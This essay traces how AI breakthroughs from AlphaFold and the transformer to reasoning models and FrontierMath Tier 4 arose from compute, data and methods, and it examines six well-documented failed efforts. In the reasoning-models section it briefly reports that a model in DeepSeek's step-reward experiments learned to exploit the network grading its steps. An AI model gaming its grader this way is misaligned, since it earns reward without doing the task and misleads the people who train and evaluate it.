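A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Finding that shape by experiment can take months or years. In the usual story, DeepMind's AlphaFold in 2020 solved the fifty-year-old problem of predicting protein structure by applying deep learning to a large public archive of known shapes. The work won Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

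The Protein Data Bank opened in 1971 with seven structures. It held about 14,000 in 2000, passed 100,000 in 2014 and had about 170,000 when DeepMind trained the 2020 version of AlphaFold. It grew steadily, with no single release comparable to the arrival of ImageNet.

The other preparation was work on inferring protein structure from evolution. Related species carry slightly different versions of the same protein. If two amino acids touch in the folded shape, a mutation in one often survives only when the other changes to match. Pairs of positions that vary together across many species are therefore likely to be in contact, and a list of contacts largely determines the shape. Researchers tried this from 1994 with modest results, because correlations also arise indirectly. If A touches B and B touches C, A and C can vary together without touching. Between 2009 and 2011 several groups found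 statistical methods that separate direct correlations from indirect ones, and in 2016 Jinbo Xu's group in Chicago predicted contacts much more accurately by feeding such correlations to a deep convolutional network.

In the contest, called CASP, organizers collect proteins whose shapes experimenters have found but not yet published, and teams predict those shapes without seeing the results. For the hardest proteins, which have no similar known structure to copy, the precision of the best contact predictions rose from 27 percent in 2014 to 47 percent in 2016 and 70 percent in 2018. Xu's group was among the leaders throughout, so the improvement did not depend on DeepMind.

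The organizers grade whole shapes from 0 to 100 with a measure called GDT. They lay the predicted shape over the real one and average the shares of amino acids that fall within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (ten-billionths of a meter) of their true positions. A prediction that scores around 90 is about as accurate as a shape found by experiment. The best team's typical score on the hardest proteins stayed between roughly 30 and 40 from 2006 to 2014 and was about 40 in 2016. The first AlphaFold scored just under 60 in 2018, and its successor scored 87 in 2020.

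The size of AlphaFold's jump depends heavily on which earlier rounds are used to estimate the trend. If the field had been gaining about 10 points a round, as it seemed to be in 2016, the 2018 result was close to two rounds of progress and the 2020 result nearly three, or about nine years of progress in four. If the trend is measured from 2006, there was almost no progress to extrapolate, and the same calculation would put AlphaFold decades early. Contact predictions, however, had been improving by about 20 points of precision a round since 2014, so someone following them would have expected much better shape predictions soon.

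The 2018 system was close to what that person would have expected, because it continued in the direction the field was already going. Like Xu's group, DeepMind trained a deep network on evolutionary correlations, but its network predicted the distances between amino acids instead of just contacts. The system produced accurate shapes for 24 of the 43 hardest targets, while the next-best team managed 14.

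The advance of 2020 came mainly from a better method. The archive had grown only a little in two years, and training took a few weeks on hardware equal to perhaps 100 to 200 GPUs, which was modest for a large AI laboratory. The DeepMind team had replaced most of the 2018 design. The new network used attention, a technique from language models, to process the related sequences and the pairs of positions together. It also produced the final coordinates directly, so training could correct all the steps together. When other researchers retrained an open copy called OpenFold on about 10,000 protein chains, less than a tenth of the usual number, it reached much of the full version's accuracy. The archive had passed 10,000 structures by about 2000, so there seem to have been enough data for years before anyone had a method that could use them, although the OpenFold researchers already knew which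 network to train.

David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington came close to AlphaFold's accuracy by the summer of 2021, working from DeepMind's brief public description. An academic group therefore had enough compute and data, and lacked only the design. AlphaFold is the strongest case here for a real departure from trend, but a poor example of convergence, because the compute and data were available before the design.

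### The transformer

Accounts of today's language models usually describe them as a combination of the transformer, text from the web and large numbers of GPUs. But the transformer built on earlier work. Early neural translation programs read a sentence one word at a time and squeezed it into a single list of numbers, from which they wrote the translation. In September 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio used a method called attention, which let the program look back at every word of the original as it wrote each new one and learn which words to weight most heavily. By 2016 several groups were using self-attention, in which each word draws on other words in the same passage.

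Google's June 2017 paper "Attention Is All You Need" removed word-by-word processing and relied on self-attention alone, so a GPU could process a whole passage in parallel. The paper also combined several smaller ideas, including running many attention calculations side by side and keeping the numbers in each from growing too large.

The transformer can be compared with the trend in translation scores. BLEU, the standard measure, scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many short word sequences it shares with human translations. On a common English-to-German test, Google's recurrent system scored 24.6 in September 2016, a larger system of a different type scored 26.0 in January 2017, and the transformer scored 28.4 in June. Between the first two results, scores rose by a bit over a third of a point a month. At that rate they would have reached 27.8 by June, so the transformer was about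 two months ahead of this very short trend.

The amount of computation needed changed more. A smaller transformer scored 27.3 with roughly a seventh of the computation that Google's 2016 system had needed. The transformer's advantage over older networks also grows with scale, as the earlier comparison with LSTMs showed, so its importance was hard to see in 2017. On charts of how well language models predict text, the trend steepened by less than a factor of two after 2017, with no obvious jump that year.

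Many later gains were also small. In one public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible, programmers cut the training time 15-fold with 21 improvements, which changed almost every part of the system. Someone who compared the first entry with the last would see a large leap, though no single entrant made one.

### GPT-3 and the scaling laws

OpenAI's GPT series made the transformer famous. The first GPT had 117 million weights in June 2018, GPT-2 had 1.5 billion in February 2019, and GPT-3 had 175 billion in May 2020. OpenAI trained each one to predict the next word in a large collection of text, an approach other groups had used since 2015 to prepare networks for language tasks. GPT-3 got wide attention because it could do many tasks after seeing a few examples in its prompt, with no further training.

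GPT-3 has 117 times as many weights as GPT-2, but other laboratories filled part of the gap. In February 2020, about three months before GPT-3, Microsoft released a model with 17 billion weights, about a tenth as many as GPT-3. The forum post *The Colliding Exponentials of AI* describes an OpenAI analysis that found the compute used by the largest AI training runs had been doubling every 3.4 months since 2012. At that rate a tenfold increase takes about eleven months, so if model size had followed the same trend, GPT-3 would have been about eight months early compared with Microsoft's model. GPT-3's compute was in line with the trend. OpenAI's data stop in 2018, but the post finds that GPT-3, with an estimated training cost of $4.6 million, landed in the range that the trend predicted for 2020.

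Researchers had also measured what the extra compute would buy. A language model's loss is its average surprise at the word that actually comes next, so a lower loss means better prediction. In December 2017 researchers at Baidu, a Chinese technology company, showed that the errors of several kinds of network fall along a power law as training data increase. They used older designs, including LSTMs, so such regularities did not begin with the transformer. In January 2020, four months before GPT-3, OpenAI researchers published similar laws for transformers. With enough data and a suitably large network, they found that loss falls roughly as

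loss ∝ (compute)<sup>−0.05</sup>

Each doubling of compute multiplies the loss by 2<sup>−0.05</sup>, or 0.966, a reduction of 3.4 percent. A model with a loss of 2.50 would drop to about 2.41 after one doubling and to about 1.77 after ten, a thousandfold increase in compute. Halving the loss takes 20 doublings, or about a million times as much compute. The gain from each doubling is small but dependable, which gave OpenAI a reason to spend money on a much larger model.

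GPT-3's loss was close to what the scaling laws predicted. The laws offered a way out of gwern's trap, described in the last section, because small, cheap experiments could now justify a large one. But the laws predict loss, and nobody had a formula for when a model would gain abilities that surprised people, such as doing arithmetic or writing usable code. Those abilities may look sudden even when the loss falls smoothly, though how sudden they look depends partly on the measure.

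Many people date the breakthrough to ChatGPT in November 2022, two and a half years after GPT-3. By then OpenAI had been selling access to earlier models for more than two years, and it had published its method of training a model on human judgments in January 2022. ChatGPT put a somewhat better model on a free chat page, and the sharp jump was in the number of users rather than in what the model could do.

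Of the systems in this section, language models had the smoothest progress before and after their famous dates. All three inputs contributed, but they grew together over years, and companies' spending decisions set how fast two of them grew.

### Reasoning models

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first widely used reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a comparable model, with a paper explaining how it was trained. The central technique is reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model attempts a math or programming problem many times, a program checks each final answer, and training makes the reasoning that led to correct answers more likely.

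The usual account treats this as a new paradigm that arrived in late 2024. Its parts had been around for two or three years:

- In October 2021 OpenAI trained a second network to pick the best of many attempted solutions to school math problems.
- In January 2022 Google researchers found that large models solve more problems when the prompt contains examples with the working written out.
- In March 2022 a team from Stanford and Google retrained a model on those of its own explanations that had ended in a right answer.
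- The same year, researchers at the software company Salesforce used reinforcement learning to reward a model for programs that passed automatic tests.
- In February 2024 DeepSeek used the reinforcement learning algorithm that later trained R1 on a smaller math model.

The scores show either a jump or steady progress, depending on the exam. On the AIME, a difficult contest for American high school students, OpenAI's GPT-4o got 12 percent of the 2024 questions right and o1 got 74 percent. On MATH, an older collection of competition problems, the best published scores were about 7 percent in 2021, 50 percent in mid-2022, 78 percent in May 2023 and 95 percent for o1 in September 2024. The 2023 score took a lot of computation, because the procedure generated 1,860 solutions per problem and chose among them. Part of o1's advance was reaching that kind of performance in a single attempt.

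DeepSeek's paper, unusually, has a section on unsuccessful attempts. The team tried rewarding each step of the working instead of only the final answer. It was hard to define a step and harder to judge whether one was right, and the model learned to exploit the network judging the steps. Inspired by AlphaGo, the team also tried Monte Carlo tree search. Go offers about 250 legal moves at each turn, but a sentence can continue in vastly more ways. When the team limited the choices to make the search manageable, the model got stuck on poor lines of reasoning. It was also difficult to train a network to evaluate half-finished answers, as AlphaGo's did for half-finished games.

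Those attempts failed despite having capable models, plenty of checkable problems and a method with a famous record. A history of reasoning models based only on successes would include the simple reward for right answers but omit the two more elaborate schemes, which many researchers at the time thought more promising. DeepSeek reported its failures, so readers can compare them with its successes, but most other laboratories have not published comparable lists.

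Moonshot, another Chinese company, published a similar model in the same week as R1, and its team likewise reported using neither tree search nor step-by-step rewards. The timing resembles the cluster of GPU networks around 2010 and has the same weakness as evidence, since both teams already knew from o1 that long chains of reasoning could work. Strong base models were also necessary, because a model that never gets a problem right receives no reward to learn from. That requirement helps explain why techniques from 2022 produced much larger gains in 2024, and it is the part of the reasoning story that fits convergence best.

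### FrontierMath Tier 4

FrontierMath is a set of difficult, unpublished math problems with answers that a computer can check. The research group Epoch AI added the hardest part, Tier 4, on July 11, 2025. Professors and postdocs wrote most of its 50 problems, each of which typically condenses a few weeks of research. The best score was about 5 percent at launch, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent in September 2026, according to QbitAI (量子位) in *The Last High Wall of AI Mathematics Has Fallen* (2026). Judged only by those two scores, this is among the steepest rises in the history of AI testing. The table gives the record scores in between. Two problems are public, so the scores cover the other 48 in the old version and 41 in the corrected one.

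| Date | System | Version | Score | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | o4-mini (OpenAI) | Old | 6% | 3 of 48 |
| By October 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (Google) | Old | 10% | 5 of 48 |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro (OpenAI) | Old | 13% | 6 of 48 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | Old | 19% | 9 of 48 |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | Old | 31% | 15 of 48 |
| First half of 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | Old | 38% | 18 of 48 |
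| First half of 2026 | AI Co-Mathematician (Google DeepMind) | Old | 48% | 23 of 48 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | Corrected | 88% | 36 of 41 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Corrected | 97.6% | 40 of 41 |

The first figure is from Wolf (2025), *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*, which notes that most leading models scored zero. The next ones are from Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* and *FrontierMath Tier 4*. *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes GPT-5 Pro's one-problem lead as too small to be meaningful. *AI Co-Mathematician* had the highest score on the old version. It is an environment in which several AI agents run literature searches, calculations and checks in parallel over long sessions.

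The largest step in the table, from 48 to 88 percent, coincides with a change in the test. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced the corrected version on June 12, after an audit found errors in 42 percent of the problems across all tiers. A model that solved a faulty problem correctly would often have been marked wrong. Scores rose for every model in the corrected version. The change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 12 corrected problems and 7 removed problems in Tier 4.

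GPT-5.4 Pro solved 18 of the 48 old problems, or 38 percent. If none of those 18 was faulty, removing seven problems it had missed would raise its score to 44 percent without any improvement in the model. If it could also have solved all 12 corrected problems, it would have had 30 of 41, or 73 percent. The corrections alone could therefore account for anything from 6 to 35 of the 50 points between GPT-5.4 Pro and Claude Fable 5.

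In an earlier change, on November 13, 2025, Epoch AI raised the amount of text models could process per problem tenfold after they kept running out of room, according to the log in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. Some of the gain that winter may reflect this increase. The exact scores are also uncertain by about one problem. QbitAI reports 90.2 percent for Claude Fable 5, while the comparison table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 87.8 percent, a difference of one problem out of 41.

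Leaks do not seem to explain the rise. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has exclusive access to 28 of the 48 old problems, so Epoch AI compared results on those with results on the 20 it kept back. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 and 10 of the 20, according to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. GPT-5.4 Pro also did better on the problems OpenAI had not seen. Some solutions did take shortcuts. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* describes one problem that GPT-5.4 Pro appears to have solved by finding a 2011 paper unknown to the problem's author. Jay Pantone, a mathematician at Marquette University, said that models had solved two of his problems with numerical tricks he had not intended. He also wrote the last problem to be solved, and said GPT-6 Astra's solution was close to his own.

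The number of problems solved by at least one model grew more evenly than the record score. It was 3 at launch, 9 in October 2025, 17 in January 2026 and 20 after GPT-5.4, all on the old version of the benchmark. A single model's score lags behind this total because models solve different problems on different attempts, but it catches up as they become more reliable.

Tier 4 has no scores from before July 2025, but the easier tiers do. Leading models solved under 2 percent of the easier problems in November 2024. According to Live Science's *AI outsmarted 30 of the world's top mathematicians at secret meeting*, o4-mini could solve around 20 percent by April 2025, which is why Epoch AI built a harder tier. Scores on Tier 4 reached 19 percent in November 2025, about seven months after the easier tiers reached a similar level. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think scored 29 percent on the easier tiers and 10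 percent on Tier 4, and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50 and 38 percent. By June 2026 Claude Fable 5 scored almost the same on both, at 87 and 88 percent. Anyone who assumed that Tier 4 would follow the easier tiers several months later would have expected a steep rise, though probably not such a fast one at the end. Epoch AI had suggested that some of the Tier 4 problems might remain unsolved by AI for decades.

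No single new ingredient stands out in this history. Three companies held the top score in turn, and each new model came with more training, longer reasoning and better use of tools such as running code. The final record also did not coincide with a leap in general ability. On Epoch AI's broad index of capabilities, GPT-6 Astra scored 166, against 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and it trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering, as Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. The progress was real and very fast, but looking only at the first and last scores makes it seem like one event.

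Epoch AI has since moved to unsolved problems. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) chose 68 open questions from a list associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős and gave five AI systems up to $300 per problem to find a computer-checkable proof. GPT-6 Astra solved two and the others solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom set the list in advance and counted the results on all 68 because the mathematician Terence Tao had complained about the celebrated cases in which AI has settled open problems: "Successes are announced and failures are not."

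## Which efforts had the ingredients and still fell short?

Terence Tao's complaint about mathematics also applies to the history of AI, where writers mostly remember large, embarrassing failures, so a project's reputation is a poor guide to whether it failed. Ballatore and Natale (2023), in *Technological failures, controversies and the myth of AI*, treat failures as cultural constructions rather than objective events. Yet they list Japan's Fifth Generation project and the American Strategic Computing program as failures, although the institute that ran the Japanese project calls it a success.

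Each case here meets two conditions. Sources from the time show its backers saying that hardware, method, and data or knowledge were ready to combine, and the result fell well short of what they had promised. These conditions exclude projects whose backers openly called them long shots and projects that people called hopeless only afterward.

The list is still selective, because it includes only failures that left documents behind. Roland and Shiman (2002) recount in *Strategic Computing* that DARPA, the Pentagon research agency that ran the program of that name, commissioned their history and then tried to cancel it. A new office director thought readers would see a favorable history as a whitewash and the agency's enemies would use a critical one against it. Roland finished the book anyway. By his account, DARPA may fail in 85 percent of its attempts, and few of those failures have a book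 about them. The six cases below therefore cannot show how often having the ingredients leads to a breakthrough, but they show what was missing when backers thought they had everything.

### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry set up an institute called ICOT to develop, in about ten years, a new type of computer that would draw conclusions from large stores of knowledge. A committee had already met well over 100 times over three years to choose the goals, according to a summary by Koichi Furukawa, one of the project's researchers, in Kahaner (1993), *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary*. The planners wanted a prototype with 1,000 processors that could make 100 million to 1 billion logical inferences per second.

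The method was logic programming, in which a programmer writes facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them. Given a list of parents and their children, and the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent, the computer can find everyone's grandparents. Each use of a rule is roughly one inference. The planners expected logic programming to help with both of their aims, reasoning with knowledge and dividing work among many processors. ICOT describes the computer as a combination of two new technologies that would also benefit from rapidly improving chips.

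The project meets the first part of the rule only loosely. Furukawa says it involved many unknown technologies and a number of risky goals. One gap was in the method, because the team began with Prolog, the best-known logic language, and found that it had no basic way to express several processes running at once. Kazunori Ueda, one of the researchers, solved the problem by inventing a new language, and Furukawa calls this invention the most important achievement for the project's success.

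*A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the total investment at ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, and the staff at around 100 young engineers. The project built several parallel machines, including one with 512 processors and one with 256. On the 256-processor machine, a theorem-proving program ran 220 times as fast as on a single processor, so the parallel hardware worked well on at least one suitable problem. Furukawa expected a circuit board in 2000 to make 20 million inferences per second, 100 times as many as a board in the project's machines. That implies about 200,000 per processor, so the 512-processor machine could have reached about 100 million, the bottom of the target range.

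The machines fell short in practical use. Ehud Shapiro (1992), an Israeli computer scientist whose own logic language had influenced the project, judged that ICOT had met its technical goals. But he and other supporters had hoped that ten years would be enough to prove logic programming superior and get commercial uses well under way, and neither had happened. He blamed this partly on a shortage of time, but more on the artificial setting, in which ICOT's own researchers developed the applications instead of people who needed them.

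Tick (1992), in *ICOT Evaluation Report*, notes that most foreign researchers praised the vision and named the lack of commercially competitive hardware as the main failure. Most of the major programs ran only on ICOT's own special machines, and Shapiro warned that the software would die without further support. A two-year follow-up project set out to move the programs to ordinary Unix machines.

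Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, reply that the government was paying for basic research to benefit the whole world, not to improve Japan's industrial competitiveness. This is a fair defense against critics who wanted products, but it does not answer Shapiro, whose standard was whether logic programming had proved better than the alternatives.

### DARPA's Strategic Computing program

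The American program claimed convergence more explicitly. DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983) lists seven areas of recent progress, including expert systems (programs that apply rules taken from human specialists), machine vision and speech, parallel computers, and chip design and manufacturing. It states that these separate advances "can be jointly exploited" to create machine intelligence.

The plan gives an example of why the military wanted such machines. In a recent conflict, four aircraft approached a computer-controlled radar in a group and then split up in four directions. The radar wavered around the point midway between them until it lost all four. Programmers fixed the problem easily, but only several days later and far from the fighting. DARPA wanted computers that could adapt on the spot, and it promised three applications: a vehicle that drove itself, an electronic assistant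 for fighter pilots, and a system to help run the battles of an aircraft carrier group.

DARPA estimated that the first five years would cost about $600 million. It planned to spend $295 million in the first three, with 54 percent going to the underlying technology and 16 percent to the applications. Roland later found through a Freedom of Information request that the program had spent $1 billion by 1993.

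Robert Kahn, who conceived the program, drew it as a pyramid, with chips and research tools at the bottom, then computer designs, then AI software, and machine intelligence at the top. He expected progress to move from the bottom up. Robert Cooper, the head of DARPA, wanted the three applications to drive the technology forward on a schedule. According to the Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, Kahn considered such scheduling largely futile. Cooper also seemed to understand how uncertain the work was, but thought DARPA had to pitch it this way to get a larger computing budget. A claim that the ingredients are ready may therefore be partly a sales argument, which makes it weaker evidence of what the experts believed.

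The program's parts had very uneven results. Roland and Shiman report that speech recognition and language understanding met or exceeded the goals set in 1983. The navy got two working expert systems for planning and analysis. Software for scheduling military transport was reportedly useful enough in the Gulf War of 1991 to justify all of the program's spending on AI. Massively parallel computers became practical, but they were hard to program, and Thinking Machines, which made the best-known one, stopped building hardware.

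Expert systems and vision, the two technologies that had looked most promising, disappointed most. Nobody built a general expert system that combined the various reasoning techniques, and no vision program could reliably turn millions of data points into a coherent picture. DARPA canceled the vehicle, which could not work without vision, and also canceled the pilot's assistant. By the late 1980s the agency had quietly redirected the money toward fast numerical computing, and Congress never demanded an accounting.

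Roland and Shiman argue that Strategic Computing "failed for want of connection". The program went through at least eight management schemes, its leaders changed often, and budget cuts in 1986 and 1987 disrupted the work. But they also doubt that better management would have saved it. Apollo's engineers could plan how to fit the spacecraft's parts together because those parts already existed or were within reach, while Strategic Computing still had to invent some of its parts and so could not plan in advance how to connect them.

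Such a program can look ready and still be unlikely to succeed. Suppose each of the seven areas had an 80 percent chance of delivering what the others needed, and the chances were independent. The chance that all seven would deliver is then 0.8<sup>7</sup>, or about 21 percent, even though each group of experts could have been right to feel confident about its own area. The real chances were not independent, since one budget cut could harm all seven areas at once. This would make complete success somewhat more likely than 21 percent, but also make widespread failure more likely.

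*ARPA and SCI*, a review of the book on gwern's website, suggests that the time was not yet ripe for many of the goals. But in 1983 DARPA had also used the word "ripe" for the AI ideas it meant to develop. DARPA's judgment turned out wrong, and the review's later judgment rests mainly on the outcome.

### Google's network for YouTube pictures

In June 2012, three months before AlexNet's contest win, Google announced that a neural network had learned to recognize cats without labeled examples. Quoc Le, Jeff Dean, Andrew Ng and their colleagues had taken one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos. They trained a network with 1 billion weights on these images for three days, using 1,000 machines with 16,000 processor cores in total.

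The network was an autoencoder, which learns to turn a picture into an internal code and then rebuild the picture from that code. It needs no labels because its output is compared with the original picture. Earlier autoencoders had mostly learned simple features such as edges, and Le's team suspected that the cause was too little compute, so they had a clear reason to think scale was the last missing ingredient. Unlabeled pictures were also almost unlimited, while ImageNet had taken years to label.

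The experiment partly confirmed this. One neuron could tell pictures with faces from pictures without them 81.7 percent of the time, although nobody had labeled any faces. After further training on labeled ImageNet pictures in about 22,000 categories, the network named the right category 15.8 percent of the time, compared with 9.3 percent for the best earlier method.

But the same network got 13.6 percent without training on YouTube pictures, so the 10 million pictures contributed 2.2 of the 6.5 points gained. The rest came from training a large network on ordinary labels. AlexNet, which learned only from labeled pictures, did much better with far less hardware. On an ImageNet collection with about 10,000 categories, it was right 32.6 percent of the time, compared with 19.2 percent for Google's network.

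This is the mildest of the six failures. The team set a record, and its claims were more careful than the newspaper stories about a machine that taught itself. But plentiful unlabeled pictures did not replace scarce labels as hoped, and for several years most vision researchers used labels. The team also used the wrong kind of hardware. In 2013 Ng's group at Stanford trained a network of the same size on only three machines with GPUs.

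### Watson for Oncology

After Watson won *Jeopardy!* in 2011, IBM looked for medical uses for the system. In 2012 it began working with Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York, on a program to recommend treatments. When IBM announced the first commercial Watson products in February 2013, it described all three ingredients as in place. Watson ran 240 percent faster than it had on television and fit on a single server. It had taken in more than 600,000 pieces of medical evidence and two million pages from journals and clinical trials. It used the same method that had just beaten the best human players.

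IBM later spent about $4 billion on companies that held health data. In a separate project, the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62 million on a Watson adviser and then put it on hold, according to an audit by the University of Texas. In 2018 the medical news site STAT reported that, according to internal IBM documents, specialists had found "unsafe and incorrect" treatment recommendations. In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell the data and software of its health division, reportedly for more than $1 billion.

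Hospitals tested Watson for Oncology by counting how often it agreed with their own doctors. It agreed 93 percent of the time in a study of breast cancer patients in India and 49 percent in one of colon cancer patients in South Korea. These figures don't measure whether the advice helped patients, since the doctors may have been wrong, but they suggest that a system trained in New York would not work equally well everywhere.

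The usual explanation is that Watson lacked the right data, despite its two million pages. A quiz question has one short answer that usually appears somewhere in print, while choosing a cancer treatment depends on the patient's history, other illnesses and wishes. Watson had trouble reading doctors' notes, and journal articles seldom state what to do for a particular patient. IBM therefore relied on Memorial Sloan Kettering's doctors, who trained the system largely on hypothetical patients, a few hundred or fewer for some cancers. In 2013, a page count would have suggested that the data were ready, but Watson had too few records linking real patients to treatments and results.

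### OpenAI's robot hand

In 2016 OpenAI announced that it wanted a robot to do basic housework. By its own account the hardware was ready, since it planned to buy the robot off the shelf. It believed that learning algorithms could eventually become reliable enough for general-purpose use, and it planned to get the data from simulation.

By October 2019 OpenAI had trained a robotic hand to solve a Rubik's Cube. An existing algorithm worked out which faces to turn, and a neural network controlled the hand to turn them without dropping the cube. The network trained in simulation for the equivalent of 13,000 years, using the same reinforcement learning program that had trained OpenAI's system for the video game Dota 2. Simulated physics never quite matches real physics, so the team kept changing the size of the cube, the friction and other conditions as the network improved. Training under varied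 conditions made the network more likely to work on the real hand.

The real hand solved the cube 60 percent of the time when the scramble took 15 turns to undo, and 20 percent of the time when it took 26, the most any scramble needs. OpenAI presented the result as evidence that reinforcement learning could solve physical problems as well as virtual ones. But 13,000 years of simulated training had produced one unreliable skill, and housework requires hundreds.

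In July 2021 Wojciech Zaremba, who had led OpenAI's robotics team, said that the company had disbanded it. He explained that the team had believed it could go very far with data it generated itself, but he now thought OpenAI could make much faster progress in areas with plenty of existing data. He also thought that training a model first on a large existing dataset was a far more efficient way to make it capable. GPT-3 had come out a year earlier, and its success had changed what everyone at OpenAI considered a good use of compute.

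### Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth

Meta's Llama 4 language models are a recent case in which the ingredients had already worked for others. In October 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told investors that the company was training the models on more than 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a larger cluster than any he had seen reported elsewhere. In January 2025 he predicted that Llama 4 would become the leading model that year and said Meta would invest $60 billion to $65 billion in 2025, mostly in AI infrastructure. In April Meta released two smaller models and previewed the largest, Behemoth, which had nearly 2 trillion weights. Meta said Behemoth, still in training, beat leading rivals on several science and math tests.

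In May *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Meta had delayed Behemoth because its engineers were struggling to improve the model enough. In July *The New York Times* reported that Meta had finished training Behemoth but delayed its release because of poor internal results, and that teams had stopped testing it. By then Meta had set up a new AI laboratory under new leaders.

SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, blamed several of Meta's technical decisions. Meta had split long texts into blocks in a way that made it harder for the model to follow an argument from one block to the next. Midway through training, it had changed how the model distributed work among its parts. It had also switched to text from its own web crawler before it was good at cleaning that text. These explanations come from outsiders and anonymous insiders, so they are less well supported than Roland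 and Shiman's, which rest on interviews and documents.

The time was clearly ripe for Meta's Behemoth, because other companies built better models in the same months with the same general method and similar chips. Convergence stories usually use "method" to mean a published design. Meta had that but apparently lacked some of the unpublished skill needed to train a model of this size, which a historian could not have seen in a list of Meta's resources.

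### How many published methods survive a second test

The six cases are large, one-of-a-kind projects, but smaller techniques allow something closer to a count. In 2021 Sharan Narang and colleagues at Google published *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* Most of the many changes to the transformer that researchers had proposed since 2017 had become neither standard nor discredited. Narang's team put dozens of variants into one shared program, trained them on the same data, and compared them on tasks that included answering questions, summarizing news and translating.

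Most of the changes did not meaningfully improve the results. A few did, including certain formulas for a neuron's output, a simpler way of keeping the network's numbers in a steady range, and designs that split a network into specialized parts and use only some of them for each word. Several of these later became common in large language models. The team suspected that many of the original gains had depended on details of the code used in the first tests.

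All of these changes came from published papers, and authors rarely publish a change that did worse in their own tests. Narang's team was therefore testing changes that had already shown gains, and most of them did not show gains again. The share of all attempted ideas that work must be even lower, since few laboratories report failures as DeepSeek did in its paper on R1.

In 2023 a team led by Jean Kaddour re-examined several techniques for training language models with less compute. The techniques lost their advantages when the ordinary method had the same compute budget and a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) that shrank properly toward the end of training. In 2025 Kaiyue Wen and colleagues at Stanford compared ten procedures for adjusting weights. Inventors of new procedures had claimed that theirs trained models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as the standard one. After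 the team carefully tuned every procedure, the best were 1.4 times as fast on a model with 100 million weights but only 1.1 times as fast on one with 8 billion.

Small tests can hide the value of a method, as gwern argues, but that last result suggests that they can also exaggerate it. Narang's models had about 220 million weights, so some of the changes that he found useless might help a much larger network, and some that he found useful might not. The tests don't show how often a combination of hardware, data and method fails. But a forecaster who counts a method as ready because a paper reports a gain will often be wrong, and a convergence forecast that needs several such methods at once will be wrong more often.

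### Too early, or wrong?

Defenders of a failed project often reply that it was simply too early, and Roland and Shiman's own book contains an example. They mention the new connectionism, a movement of the late 1980s that modeled computers on the connections between neurons and came into contact with Strategic Computing. They note that it lost prominence before the program ended. That was a reasonable summary of neural networks in 2002, but ten years later AlexNet won the ImageNet contest.

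The reply is easier to judge if we ask separately whether people later reached the aim and whether they used the original method.

| Effort | Was the aim reached later? | Did the original method do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation | Partly: parallel processing became standard, and programs now reason over written knowledge | No; language models learn from text instead of hand-written rules |
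| Strategic Computing's vehicle | Yes: driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities | Mostly not; they rely on laser sensors, detailed maps and trained networks |
| Google's YouTube network | Yes: training without labels became common | Partly; later autoencoders set a harder task |
| Watson for Oncology | Partly: language models do well on medical examinations | No |
| OpenAI's robot hand | Not yet for general housework | Undecided |
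| Llama 4 Behemoth | Yes, by rival companies at the same time | Yes, so it was not early |

Google's network is the best candidate for an effort that was early. In 2021 researchers at Facebook (now Meta) trained a masked autoencoder, which hides three quarters of a picture and learns to fill in the missing parts. After further training on labeled ImageNet pictures, it identified 87.8 percent of test pictures correctly, at the time the best result for any method that used only ImageNet pictures. Learning from pictures without labels had been a sound idea, but the successful version needed a design from after 2012 and a harder training task, so more compute alone would probably not have made Google's network succeed.

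Most of the other efforts were early in their aim but not in their method. This distinction matters for forecasting because, if AI keeps improving, almost every failed project will eventually seem to have had the right aim. People have wanted machines that drive, talk and give medical advice for as long as there have been computers. A claim that a method was early is more specific, because it implies that the same method will work once the missing input arrives.

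Logic programming has since gained the speed and much of the knowledge it may have lacked, but no general reasoning machine has followed. A free version of Prolog now makes 20 million or more inferences per second on one core of a recent processor, so a server with 50 cores can match the Fifth Generation project's upper target of 1 billion if the work divides evenly. The Cyc project in Texas, which began in 1984, spent decades writing down tens of millions of facts and rules about the everyday world. Defenders can still argue that this was too few, or that nobody combined the speed and the knowledge properly. Logic also has a role in systems that write computer-checkable proofs, although neural networks now do much of the searching.

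It is harder to tell at the time whether an effort is too early or simply wrong. One sign is whether results improve when researchers add more of the input that is supposedly missing. Strategic Computing's managers could have asked whether vision programs recognized roads better on faster computers or only made the same mistakes faster. The Fifth Generation's tests mostly measured speed. Running a theorem prover 220 times as fast is an achievement, but it does not show that more inferences lead to better answers to the questions people care about. The scaling laws for language models did provide this kind of evidence, and OpenAI had them before it built GPT-3.

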